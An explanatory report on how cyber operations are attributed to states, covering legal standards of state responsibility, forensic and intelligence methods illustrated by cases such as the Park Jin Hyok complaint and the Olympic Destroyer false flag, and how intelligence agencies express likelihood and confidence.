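# Evidentiary and legal standards for publicly attributing cyber operations to states

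## What it means to blame a state for a cyber operation

Attributing a cyber operation means establishing who is responsible for breaking into other people's computers to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. A government that blames another state may expel its diplomats or ask allies to join the accusation, and in some circumstances it may act against the accused state in ways that international law would otherwise forbid.

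Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic and other evidence to identify the machines, tools and people behind an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to say, usually in public, that another state is responsible. Legal attribution treats an act as the act of a state under the international rules on state responsibility. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report by a joint group of Chinese and European scholars. They write that political and legal attribution often rest on technical findings, but that only legal attribution counts towards a state's responsibility under international law.

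### One intrusion, three kinds of attribution

Suppose somebody wipes the land registry of a small country, Arland, and nobody there can buy or sell a house for three weeks. Suspicion falls on a neighbour, Borland.

Arland's investigators recover the wiping program and trace its commands to a rented server, and from there to four employees of a private software firm in Borland's capital. This is a good technical attribution. But Arland is negotiating a gas contract with Borland, and its cabinet decides to keep quiet, so there is no political attribution. Legal attribution also fails, because the firm is private and nobody has found an order or contract connecting the wiping to Borland's government.

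In a different version of the case, investigators trace the attack to the rented server but never learn who used it. However, the attack came two days after Arland insulted Borland at a summit, and Borland has a history of similar operations. Arland's foreign minister accuses Borland at a press conference, a dozen friendly governments repeat the accusation, and three Borlandian diplomats are expelled. The attribution has succeeded politically, but the evidence behind it doesn't identify an operator and would probably not satisfy a court.

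Or suppose that the attackers destroyed every log, leaving investigators with no evidence, and that Arland accuses no one because it still wants its gas. Borland's president then announces on television that the wiping was a service to the nation and that Borland adopts it as its own. A state that acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own becomes legally responsible for it, regardless of who carried it out. The wiping is therefore legally attributable to Borland, even without a forensic finding or an accusation from Arland.

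Real cases are seldom so clearly separated. A legal case against a state nearly always relies on technical work, and a government that accuses another without any will struggle to get allies to repeat the charge. Still, a headline saying that a country "has attributed" an attack could describe any of these situations.

### When the act is wrongful, and what the victim may do

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Legal attribution establishes only the first of these elements. If a criminal gang wiped the registry for its own reasons, the wiping is a crime in Arland but not Borland's wrongful act. Arland could separately claim that Borland may have failed in a duty of its own by letting the gang operate. If Borland's army wiped the registry, attribution is easy, but Arland still has to name the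 international obligation that the wiping breached.

ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press article, summarizes a 2026 paper by two lawyers, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who surveyed the published legal views of NATO's members. They found that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate, while the United Kingdom treats it as a principle behind other rules, which no one can breach on its own. Most allies would probably see a violation where an operation causes physical damage, injury or death on another state's territory, and none where the effects are negligible. For everything in between, they weigh the scope, scale, impact and severity in each case. Arland's three weeks without a land registry, with no physical damage, fall in between. Two allied governments could therefore agree on every fact about Arland,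 including that Borland's army was responsible, and still disagree about whether Borland had broken the law.

The rules also presuppose that some person or body acted. Chen and colleagues note that automated systems and AI can now carry out parts of an operation with little or no direct human involvement, which obscures the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

Arland can accuse Borland at a press conference without establishing legal attribution, but attribution determines which responses are lawful. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats. It needs no prior wrongful act and therefore no legal attribution, so Arland may expel Borland's diplomats on suspicion alone. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful response that the law permits against a state that has committed a wrongful act, so it requires legal attribution. Arland might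 suspend its obligations under a trade treaty with Borland, or break into Borlandian government servers and disable them. A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the injury, so Arland can respond to a cyber operation by non-cyber means, but its purpose must be to bring Borland back into compliance, not to punish it.

The foreign minister's accusation is not enough to justify a countermeasure. Chen and colleagues state that political attribution cannot by itself justify one, because the justification depends on a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the target. The responding state bears the risk of error. If Arland disables Borland's servers and someone else turns out to be responsible, Arland has no legal excuse and has itself committed a wrongful act. Self-defence, which the UN Charter allows against an armed attack, requires far graver effects than a wiped registry.

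### Where the rules come from

No treaty sets out how to attribute a cyber operation to a state, so governments and lawyers apply older, general rules. The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but Articles 4 to 11, which list when conduct counts as a state's own, are widely accepted as customary law. Customary rules bind states because states follow them in practice and believe that the law requires it.

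The evidence for that status is strong. Chen and colleagues cite a UN compilation that found 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases before international courts and other bodies between 2001 and early 2016, and three later compilations that each found between 83 and 88 cases or decisions. New Zealand, Japan and South Korea have expressly said that the law of state responsibility covers cyber activities. Some scholars have asked whether cyber operations might have special attribution rules. The Articles would allow such rules, but whether any exist is still contested.

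The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, set out the test of "effective control" in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for the contra rebels. Under this test, a state is responsible for a private group's wrong only if it controlled the specific operation in which the group committed it. The court considered attribution again in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Neither case involved cyber operations, so lawyers who apply these judgments to hackers are reasoning by analogy from armed militias.

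The United Nations has discussed the subject since 1998, when Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on it, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). Six Groups of Governmental Experts followed, small bodies that included all five permanent members of the Security Council. They worked by consensus, which kept their conclusions brief. Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024) argues that the groups could do little more than acknowledge that key rules of international law apply, without analysing how.

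Two of their reports matter most for attribution. The 2015 report contains eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour, under one of which states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The 2021 report adds the incident's technical features, scale and impact, and the results of consultations between the states concerned. Both reports also say that accusations against states should be substantiated, but neither sets out a procedure for attribution. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that the norms leave states ample room to decide how to communicate an accusation, and they list attribution among the disputes that kept the 2016–17 group from agreeing on a report. A working group open to all UN members took over much of the discussion and concluded in July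 2025 with a report that, according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026), added little new. A permanent UN mechanism has replaced the working group.

Because the UN texts are so thin, much of the interpretation has moved to national position papers, in which governments set out how they read international law in cyberspace. These carry more weight than scholarship because, as Schmitt and Pakkam explain, only states can make international law or interpret it authoritatively, and a published position is evidence of what a state believes the law to be. It may be the only public evidence, since the operations themselves are usually secret. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, put the number of states with a published position at 37 of the 193 UN members in October 2026. Such positions are much more common among NATO members. Kasper and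 Veersalu counted 17 allies with their own positions and ten more covered only by a declaration the EU adopted in November 2024, which leaves five of the 32 with none.

### The Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual is the book that government lawyers are most likely to consult on cyber operations. In 2007 a wave of hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member, and government legal advisers could not readily say whether these amounted to a use of force or an armed attack. In response, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, brought together experts in 2009 to work out how existing law applied. The manual's first edition appeared in 2013 and dealt with the gravest cases, those involving armed conflict and the use of force.

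The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, came out in 2017. It added the everyday operations that fall below those thresholds and covers state responsibility and attribution at length. Nineteen international lawyers wrote it, under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter. They adopted its 154 rules only by consensus, and the commentary on each rule records where they disagreed about how it applies.

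CCDCOE sponsored the Manual but describes it as the views of its authors alone, not those of NATO, the centre or any state, so newspapers have been wrong to call it NATO's manual, as they often have. The Manual therefore binds nobody. A government can reject one of its rules without breaking any law, though it would still have to answer the argument behind the rule. The Manual is influential all the same. Schmitt and Pakkam observe that national positions tend to rely on the experts' work, and Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026) credits the Manual with shaping legal thinking in governments and militaries worldwide. Both judgments come from people close to the project: Schmitt directed it, and the Belfer Center article is by a lawyer who has worked with the Tallinn centre as an outside expert. But the reliance is visible in the position papers.

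A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is under way. CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project, again under Schmitt, to revise the rules in light of what states have since done and said, and invited experts around the world to submit comments. It will remain a non-binding work of scholarship. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (June 2025) reported that the two lawyers had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for the new edition. The five years are now up, but the book does not seem to have appeared, so the 2017 text is still current as of December 2026. Lawfare's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of one of the general editors, describes the project as ongoing. In mid-November 2026, the centre's home page still listed the Manual among its flagships but did not mention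 a third edition.

### From one indictment to joint statements

Publicly accusing states of cyber operations is a recent practice. In 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a labour organisation for commercial advantage, the first time it had publicly tied a cyber operation to another state in this way. By 2023 Rupp and Paulus could compare 164 official public attributions by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and six by Japan. The governments most often accused also began making accusations. China started making public attributions in 2020, and in June 2023 Russia's security service accused the US National Security Agency of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats. Governments also increasingly coordinated their accusations with like-minded countries. Joint statements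 became a standard form, and allies were still issuing them in 2026.

Almost all of these accusations are political. The accusers attribute an operation to a state, or a group working for it, and condemn it, but they don't declare that the state has breached international law. The 2014 indictment likewise charged five men under American criminal law and did not accuse China of an internationally wrongful act. Rupp and Paulus sorted the statements they studied by thirteen features, and the closest to a legal charge is a reference to cyber norms or other international commitments.

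Caution about evidence partly explains why governments avoid calling a cyber operation a breach of international law. Any accusation can expose intelligence sources, and a legal claim can also prompt demands for proof. Self-interest probably explains more. A government that declares a breach has to say which rule the other state broke, and then accept the same reading of that rule when its own operators break into foreign networks. Calling an operation malicious or irresponsible commits the government to much less, and if it only intends to expel a few diplomats, it has no legal need to allege a breach.

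## How investigators link an intrusion to a group and a government

Real investigations often stall where Arland's did, when investigators have identified the programmers but can't connect them to a government. To support an accusation against a state, investigators have to link the attacking machine to the person who used it, that person to a hacking group, and the group to a government body, then show that the body ordered the operation. Each link needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one doesn't make up for missing evidence for another.

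*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between the machines that enabled an intrusion, the perpetrator who launched it and the party ultimately responsible. The distinction matters in cases like the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic to websites. Hijacked devices all over the world took part, so tracing the traffic to a country gave almost no evidence of whether that country's government was responsible.

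### Three levels of analysis

Rid and Buchanan (2014) give the standard account of this work in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. They argue that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees, and reject the common view that an attack is either attributable or not. In their account, investigators work on three levels. At the tactical level, they examine how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, they try to establish what sort of campaign it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At the strategic level, they try to determine who is responsible for the attack and why they did it.

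An investigation can start above the tactical level, since an intercepted message or a political crisis can alert an agency before any technical alarm does. But certainty tends to fall as the questions get broader. Forensic specialists can often establish from files and logs how an intruder entered a network, but analysts have to infer the motive by testing rival hypotheses. Identifying the government responsible may involve a good deal of judgement that the logs don't directly support.

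### From the victim's machines to a group

Most investigations begin with a trace on the victim's network, such as a connection to a known malicious address or a file whose hash matches that of known malware. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Investigators then reconstruct what the intruder did, including which commands they typed and which files they copied. The code sometimes reveals what the intruder was looking for. Rid and Buchanan mention an espionage program that searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

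Malware can connect one intrusion to another, because programmers reuse code. How much a match proves depends on who else could have had the code. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that were not in general circulation. A match between widely traded tools proves very little. Even rare code may come from a common supplier, since the security company FireEye has described developers who provide several hacking groups with the same software.

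The attackers' servers are often a better way to identify a person. An attacker may hijack a stranger's computer, rent a server or own one. Renting leaves registration details and logs with the provider, which police can demand, so attackers try to hide the servers they use. In one technique from the Park case, discussed below, the malware looked up the internet address of a domain name but did not connect to it. Instead, it combined that address with a secret number to compute the real server's address. An investigator who only looked up the domain name would have found the wrong address.

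Investigators can use operators' working habits to link them to a group. In the 2014 American case against five Chinese officers, prosecutors showed that the hackers' servers went quiet overnight, at weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time. That pattern fits a salaried workforce in Shanghai, though anyone willing to keep odd hours could imitate it. Operators' mistakes are harder to explain away. One leader of the hacking collective Anonymous exposed his IP address when he forgot to switch on an anonymising service before joining a chat that the FBI was monitoring.

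Occasionally, one person's carelessness lets investigators connect a machine to a government body. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration records to trace the alias "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online albums, some in a folder called "office", showed military hats and a building that Hartley located in Shanghai. The building was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but staff at two rival companies were more sceptical about relying on online personas as evidence. Such photographs can establish where someone works, but not who told him to break into a particular network.

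### From a group to a government, and to an order

The choice of target narrows the list of suspects. A theft of military plans suggests an intelligence service rather than criminals, who are more likely to steal credit card numbers. The resources an operation requires also narrow the list. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges to practise on, which rules out nearly everyone except a few governments. But an apparent motive can mislead investigators. When thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, criminals were the obvious suspects, but American investigators later blamed North Korea.

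Political expectations can do worse damage here. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a handful of Saudi Shia activists sabotaged the state oil company's computers. The investigators might well assume that Iran had instigated the sabotage, even without evidence of any contact with Tehran.

Investigators usually strengthen the link to a government with intelligence from outside the victim's network, gathered from intercepted communications (signals intelligence) and informants (human intelligence). Moonlight Maze, the investigation into intrusions at the Pentagon, NASA and other American bodies that came to light in 1998, drew on both. Analysts also re-examined overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Using these sources, they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they could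 not have done from the digital traces alone.

A government's order to carry out an intrusion is the hardest thing to prove. It leaves no trace on the victim's machines. The people who know of it work for the accused state, which can refuse to let anyone question them, and an agency that has intercepted it will be reluctant to reveal how. Proof of an order matters a great deal when the operators work for a company. It isn't legally necessary when they are soldiers or intelligence officers acting in that capacity, because the state is responsible for what they do.

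The US intelligence community's 2018 guide to cyber attribution sorts the evidence into tradecraft, infrastructure, malware, intent and indicators from external sources, such as private security companies and academics. It ranks tradecraft, meaning an attacker's habitual behaviour, as the most important because habits are harder to change than tools. It also warns that others can copy a group's habits once they become public.

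### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

Governments rarely publish a whole chain of evidence. The best-known exception is an affidavit by an FBI agent, Nathan Shields, supporting criminal charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Shields (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleged that Park belonged to the team behind the Bangladesh Bank theft, the WannaCry ransomware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017, and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about North Korea's leader. Investigators used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and made about 85 formal requests to foreign countries.

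Much of the case consists of connections between two sets of accounts. Park and his colleagues at Chosun Expo, a company, used one set for ordinary paid programming, often under Park's real name. The hackers used the other set under aliases, including "Kim Hyon Woo". The two sets were supposed to be separate, but one alias account, tty198410, shared a password-protected online archive with only one other account, ttykim1018, which belonged to the Chosun Expo set. Of the 41 contacts saved in ttykim1018, the account used a read-receipt service with only two, tty198410 and an account registered to "Jin Hyok Park". The alias account tty198410 was also used to register, or was accessed from the same computer as, at least three accounts that the hackers used against victims including Sony and Bangladesh Bank.

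Internet addresses also pointed to North Korea. From early 2014 to the end of 2015, the malicious activity came from four addresses within the country's small block of 1,024. By late March 2016 it had moved to four new addresses, each higher than the old one by the same amount, as if someone had renumbered an office network. Users of one of the original addresses, and later of the address that replaced it, ran hacking operations and opened Chosun Expo accounts.

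This is strong evidence that the two sets of accounts had users in common, but weaker evidence of what Park himself did. Several people shared the accounts, as Shields acknowledged, and attacks on this scale probably needed a team. Shields therefore alleged that Park was a member of a conspiracy, and did not have to show who personally carried out the attacks.

Shared code linked the operations to each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, mentions a distinctive data table in the malware used against Sony, several banks and American defence contractors. The evidence linking Park to WannaCry is less direct than for the other operations. The affidavit contains no email account or internet address that the attackers used for the version that spread in 2017. Investigators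 linked that version to the other operations through two earlier versions, which shared code and infrastructure with those operations and resembled the 2017 version closely enough to suggest the same authors. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on nobody else having had the source code.

The evidence about North Korea's government is of another kind again:

| Link | What Shields offered | What it leaves open |
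|---|---|---|
| Park to Chosun Expo | A résumé with his photograph, sent to a client in 2011; years of work email | Little: his employment is well documented |
| Chosun Expo to the state | A foreign agency's information that the company earned money for "Lab 110", a government hacking organisation; a witness's account of a political attaché who watched staff in China | Whether the company had any official powers, and who set its tasks |
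| The accounts to officials | A man who claimed diplomatic posts used one of the main attack accounts to discuss commodity shipments | Whether he knew about the hacking |
| The attacks to an order | Heavy monitoring of internet use in North Korea, which made official approval of the accounts likely | Who, if anyone, ordered the operations |

Because North Korea controls internet access, hacking from its addresses is stronger evidence against the government than it would be in most countries. If ordinary citizens cannot get online, and those with access assume they are being watched, years of such hacking are hard to explain without official tolerance. The same reasoning would fail for an attack launched from Germany or Brazil.

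No court has tested these allegations at trial, and the Justice Department noted in its announcement that Park is presumed innocent. A grand jury later charged him again, along with Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, in *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

### What was missing for state responsibility

In their 2020 article *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, the international lawyers Mikanagi and Mačák asked whether the published evidence, if entirely true, would make the attacks legally attributable to North Korea. They concluded that it contained no direct evidence meeting any of the legal tests.

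Mikanagi and Mačák's analysis focuses on Park's employer, Chosun Expo. In his summary, Shields called Park a programmer employed by the government, which would have made attribution simple because a state is responsible for what its officials do. The rest of the affidavit describes him as an employee of Chosun Expo, a "front" for the government. The two lawyers found no evidence that Park was formally part of the state, or that North Korean law had given the company any public powers. Attribution therefore depended on whether the state had instructed, directed or controlled the hackers. No instruction had surfaced. According to the witness, staff in China gave most of their pay to the government and worked under the attaché's supervision. This suggests subordination, but the lawyers wanted evidence that North Korea had led the steps of these particular operations. The test from the *Nicaragua*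 case is "effective control", and official approval of an email account falls far short of showing such control over an attack launched from it.

North Korea's public reaction to the Sony hack didn't make the attack legally attributable to it either. Its National Defence Commission praised the hackers but denied any part in the attack, and praise isn't enough unless the state also accepts the conduct as its own.

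Shields needed probable cause to arrest one man, which did not require meeting these tests. The United States may also hold intelligence about the North Korean government that it had no reason to put in an affidavit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gap in the public record any secret intelligence would fill. Mikanagi and Mačák also allowed that a court could infer more from the evidence as a whole than from each piece alone.

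The British and American governments made different claims about who was behind the WannaCry attack. On 19 December 2017 a British minister said that "North Korean actors" linked to the Lazarus Group, security researchers' name for the hackers, were highly likely to be behind it. On the same day an American official attributed it to North Korea itself. Newspapers could fairly report both statements as blaming North Korea, but only the American official said that the North Korean government had directed the attack.

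### Planted evidence

Attackers who know what evidence investigators look for can plant it. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and covered its social media pages with slogans from a "Cyber Caliphate". Most people blamed Islamic State. But the disguise consisted mostly of slogans, and by June the malware, the servers and the timestamps in the files had led French investigators and FireEye to point to APT28, a group that researchers link to Russian intelligence.

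The malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics' computers during the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018 contained false clues about its origin. Researchers soon found resemblances to North Korean and Chinese tools. The most impressive clue was in the program's "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record which tools built it. The header in the component that wiped computers exactly matched one from earlier Lazarus malware. It was forged, which few analysts had thought an attacker would bother to do.

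Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header did not match the program it was attached to. The header described a compiler from the 1990s, but the code referred to a Microsoft component released after that compiler. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file into the program.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger, who could have been anyone with a copy of the old malware. Identifying the forger took separate evidence. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations, including the attack on the Games.

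Investigators of the Pyeongchang attack succeeded by testing independent traces against each other, since a single wrong trace can expose a forgery. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators treat any one indicator as the equivalent of DNA, capable attackers will concentrate on faking it. The Park case is fairly robust because a forger would have had to keep up years of routine business correspondence as well as fake the code. The WannaCry part of the case is more vulnerable to forgery because it relies on code similarity.

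### No common method, and the idea of an independent body

Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 well-known incidents from 1986 to 2017 and found no standard method for assessing evidence and no shared measure of confidence. They picked the cases for variety, so the review can't show how common each failing is. Even the names of groups differ between companies. FireEye uses APT28 for the group that CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear, Kaspersky calls Sofacy and Microsoft used to call Strontium. These labels don't cover exactly the same activity, because each company uses its own evidence to decide what belongs to the group. Practitioners' checklists vary too. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for analysts, has separate categories for the victim, the intent behind the targeting and traces of identity, while the American intelligence guide has five categories, divided differently.

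Everyone who publishes an attribution has a stake in it. Security companies gain customers by being the first to publish a dramatic finding. Governments choose when to accuse and seldom show their evidence. Davis and colleagues therefore proposed a standing international organisation of experts from companies, universities and other non-state bodies. It would investigate major attacks, publish its evidence and conclusions, and leave any punishment to others. States would have no formal seat.

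Microsoft paid for the RAND study and had made its own proposal in 2016, which would have let government experts take part but not let governments veto a report. A large technology company stands to gain influence from a system in which private experts judge states, so the design should be examined closely, though not dismissed for that reason.

Leaving governments out would make the body more independent but less well informed. Davis and colleagues concede that it would fail in some cases because it lacked secret intelligence. In those cases, the remaining question would probably be who gave the order, so the body would be most useful for the links that private investigators can already prove. Mikanagi and Mačák add that being able to trace malware does not qualify an expert to decide when a state is legally responsible.

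An official body for attributing cyber operations would lack the kind of treaty that supports the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2018, that organisation's member states voted to give it the power to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. They could do so because a treaty already bound them to cooperate and allowed two thirds of those voting to decide. The UN Security Council could set up a panel on cyber operations, but the Council's permanent members include states that are often accused, and a panel without powers of its own depends on what governments choose to tell it. When the UN's experts on North Korea asked China about the Park case, China replied that it had found no company registered as Chosun Expo and had no information about Park.

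In 2020, Mikanagi and Mačák saw growing demand for an independent attribution body but could identify no existing one. No body with the powers that RAND or Microsoft proposed seems to have been created since, and governments still decide for themselves when the evidence is strong enough to accuse another state.

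## How intelligence agencies state their certainty

Before a government decides whether its evidence is strong enough to accuse another state, its intelligence analysts have to tell it how sure they are, but ordinary language conveys certainty imprecisely. In 1951 American analysts warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent described this in a 1964 article, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and argued for tying such phrases to ranges of numbers.

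American and British agencies now work that way. They also rate how well founded a judgment is, and this second rating has caused considerable trouble.

### The two likelihood scales

American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. To express a probability, an analyst must choose one of seven likelihood terms or one of their seven synonyms, such as "probable" for "likely".

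The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, the military's analytic service, developed the first version in the early 2000s. The service has used the yardstick's language in its public updates on the war in Ukraine, according to a UK government news story.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
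|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

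The American ranges meet at their edges, so an estimate of exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers 78% or 50%. British agencies prefer words to numbers because most of their judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is. The gaps probably also help avoid false precision. The guidance also discourages "might", which sounds like a judgment without committing the writer to one.

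The scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst can call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which most people would hear as a warning. The two scales nearly agree at the upper end, where accusations against states usually fall.

Neither scale seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, but the amendments covered annual training and the ombuds who hears complaints about biased analysis. The British guidance dates from March 2025 and has not been updated since. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that ODNI was reorganising its analytic work, which might eventually lead to a revision.

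A former analyst argued in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that four probability bands would work better than the directive's seven, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But only the two extreme bands are that narrow, and "likely" spans 25 points. More worryingly, the analyst said that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the framework at all. By this account, analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" because the words were more effective than specific percentages. This is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, a reader who looks up "likely" in the table may find a range that the writer did not have in mind.

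### What readers make of the words

A scale only helps if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people in an online experiment, *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Participants read statements containing the directive's terms and gave the numbers they thought each term meant. One group had no guide, a second could click to open the table of ranges, a third could see a term's range by hovering over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

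Participants' readings matched the directive's ranges 32% of the time on average without a guide, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets. The other two formats made no substantial difference, presumably because people didn't bother to look.

The participants were members of the public, and ministers who regularly read intelligence may interpret the terms more accurately. But public accusations are addressed to the public, and governments that use these terms in press statements seldom print the percentages beside them. Even in the best condition, where participants could see the percentage range on the screen, a third of their interpretations fell outside it.

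### How confidence differs from likelihood

A likelihood term states how probable a claim is. A confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate.

Suppose two analysts in Arland each put the chance that Borland's intelligence service ordered the wiping of the land registry at 85%. The first relies on a single informant, who has been right before. The second has the same informant, intercepted messages between the service and the software firm, and a record of payments. Both would write "very likely", but the first might have low or moderate confidence in the estimate and the second high confidence. If the informant turns out to have lied, the first analyst has no evidence left, while the second's estimate may barely change. The UK government guidance similarly describes confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations of an estimate.

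Analysts can also have high confidence in a middling probability. If Arland knows Borland's two rival spy services well, and knows that both had the tools, the access and a motive, its analysts might have high confidence that there is a roughly even chance the military one was responsible. More evidence of the same kind would not change that estimate.

To avoid confusion, Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A minister who reads "we have high confidence that Borland was likely responsible" may well remember it as "highly likely". The analyst instead writes two sentences, such as "Borland's service very likely ordered the wiping. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because most of the evidence comes from one informant." The second sentence also lets the minister ask about the informant.

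Senior officials had complained about confidence statements, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the president's daily briefing separate the two measures. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies.

### A rating that nobody defined

Separating the sentences did not settle what a confidence level means. This history comes from a paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own school. The paper uses information up to April 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it in response to a freedom of information request. It traces the modern practice to the aftermath of the 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which had used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring agencies to express uncertainty properly. The first version of Directive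 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels.

Agencies therefore wrote their own definitions. Most used three levels and gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception, so "high confidence" could rest on different criteria at different agencies. The 2015 revision lists possible grounds for confidence, including the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but still doesn't explain what separates moderate from high. Analysts appeared to default to "moderate" for most products. Readers learn very little from a rating that is nearly always the same, but the paper gives no count, so the size of the problem is unclear.

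A deeper objection is that likelihood and confidence, though distinct, cannot vary independently, because the same facts affect both. Poor sources lower an analyst's confidence and should also move the probability away from certainty. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, with moderate confidence, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because such weak grounds do not justify near certainty.

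The researchers put four options to their readers:

- Reinforce the levels, by keeping them and writing clearer common guidance.
- Refine them, by rebuilding the concept so that it leads rigorously from evidence to rating.
- Replace them with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

Clearer guidance is the easiest of these to carry out, but it depends on the underlying idea being sound, and the researchers suspected it wasn't. They asked for a trial, which might fail, before anyone issued new rules. ODNI has since amended the directive but has not changed the passage on confidence.

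British agencies have gone somewhat further, with a common tool that analysts use to evaluate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. Analysts also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. That explanation is probably more useful than the confidence rating to a reader who has to decide whether to expel diplomats.

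### Why a chain is weaker than its links

According to ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), an attribution is usually a series of judgments. Each judgment has its own probability of being correct, and these probabilities compound.

Take Arland's case against Borland in three steps, each estimated on the assumption that the one before it is true:

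1. Four employees of the software firm wiped the registry: 90%.
2. If they did, they were working for Borland's intelligence service and not for a private client: 90%.
3. If they were, the service ordered this operation and did not merely hear of it afterwards: 85%.

The probability that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.6885, or about 69%, so Arland has nearly one chance in three of being wrong about at least one of them. On the American scale, the whole account is only "likely", even though every step is "very likely".

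Steps at 80% and 95% are both described as "very likely". Three steps at 80% together give 51%, a roughly even chance, while three at 95% give 86%, which is still "very likely", so readers cannot tell from the wording alone how likely the combined conclusion is. A foreign minister who receives three paragraphs, each containing "very likely", could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the accusation as a whole is very likely too.

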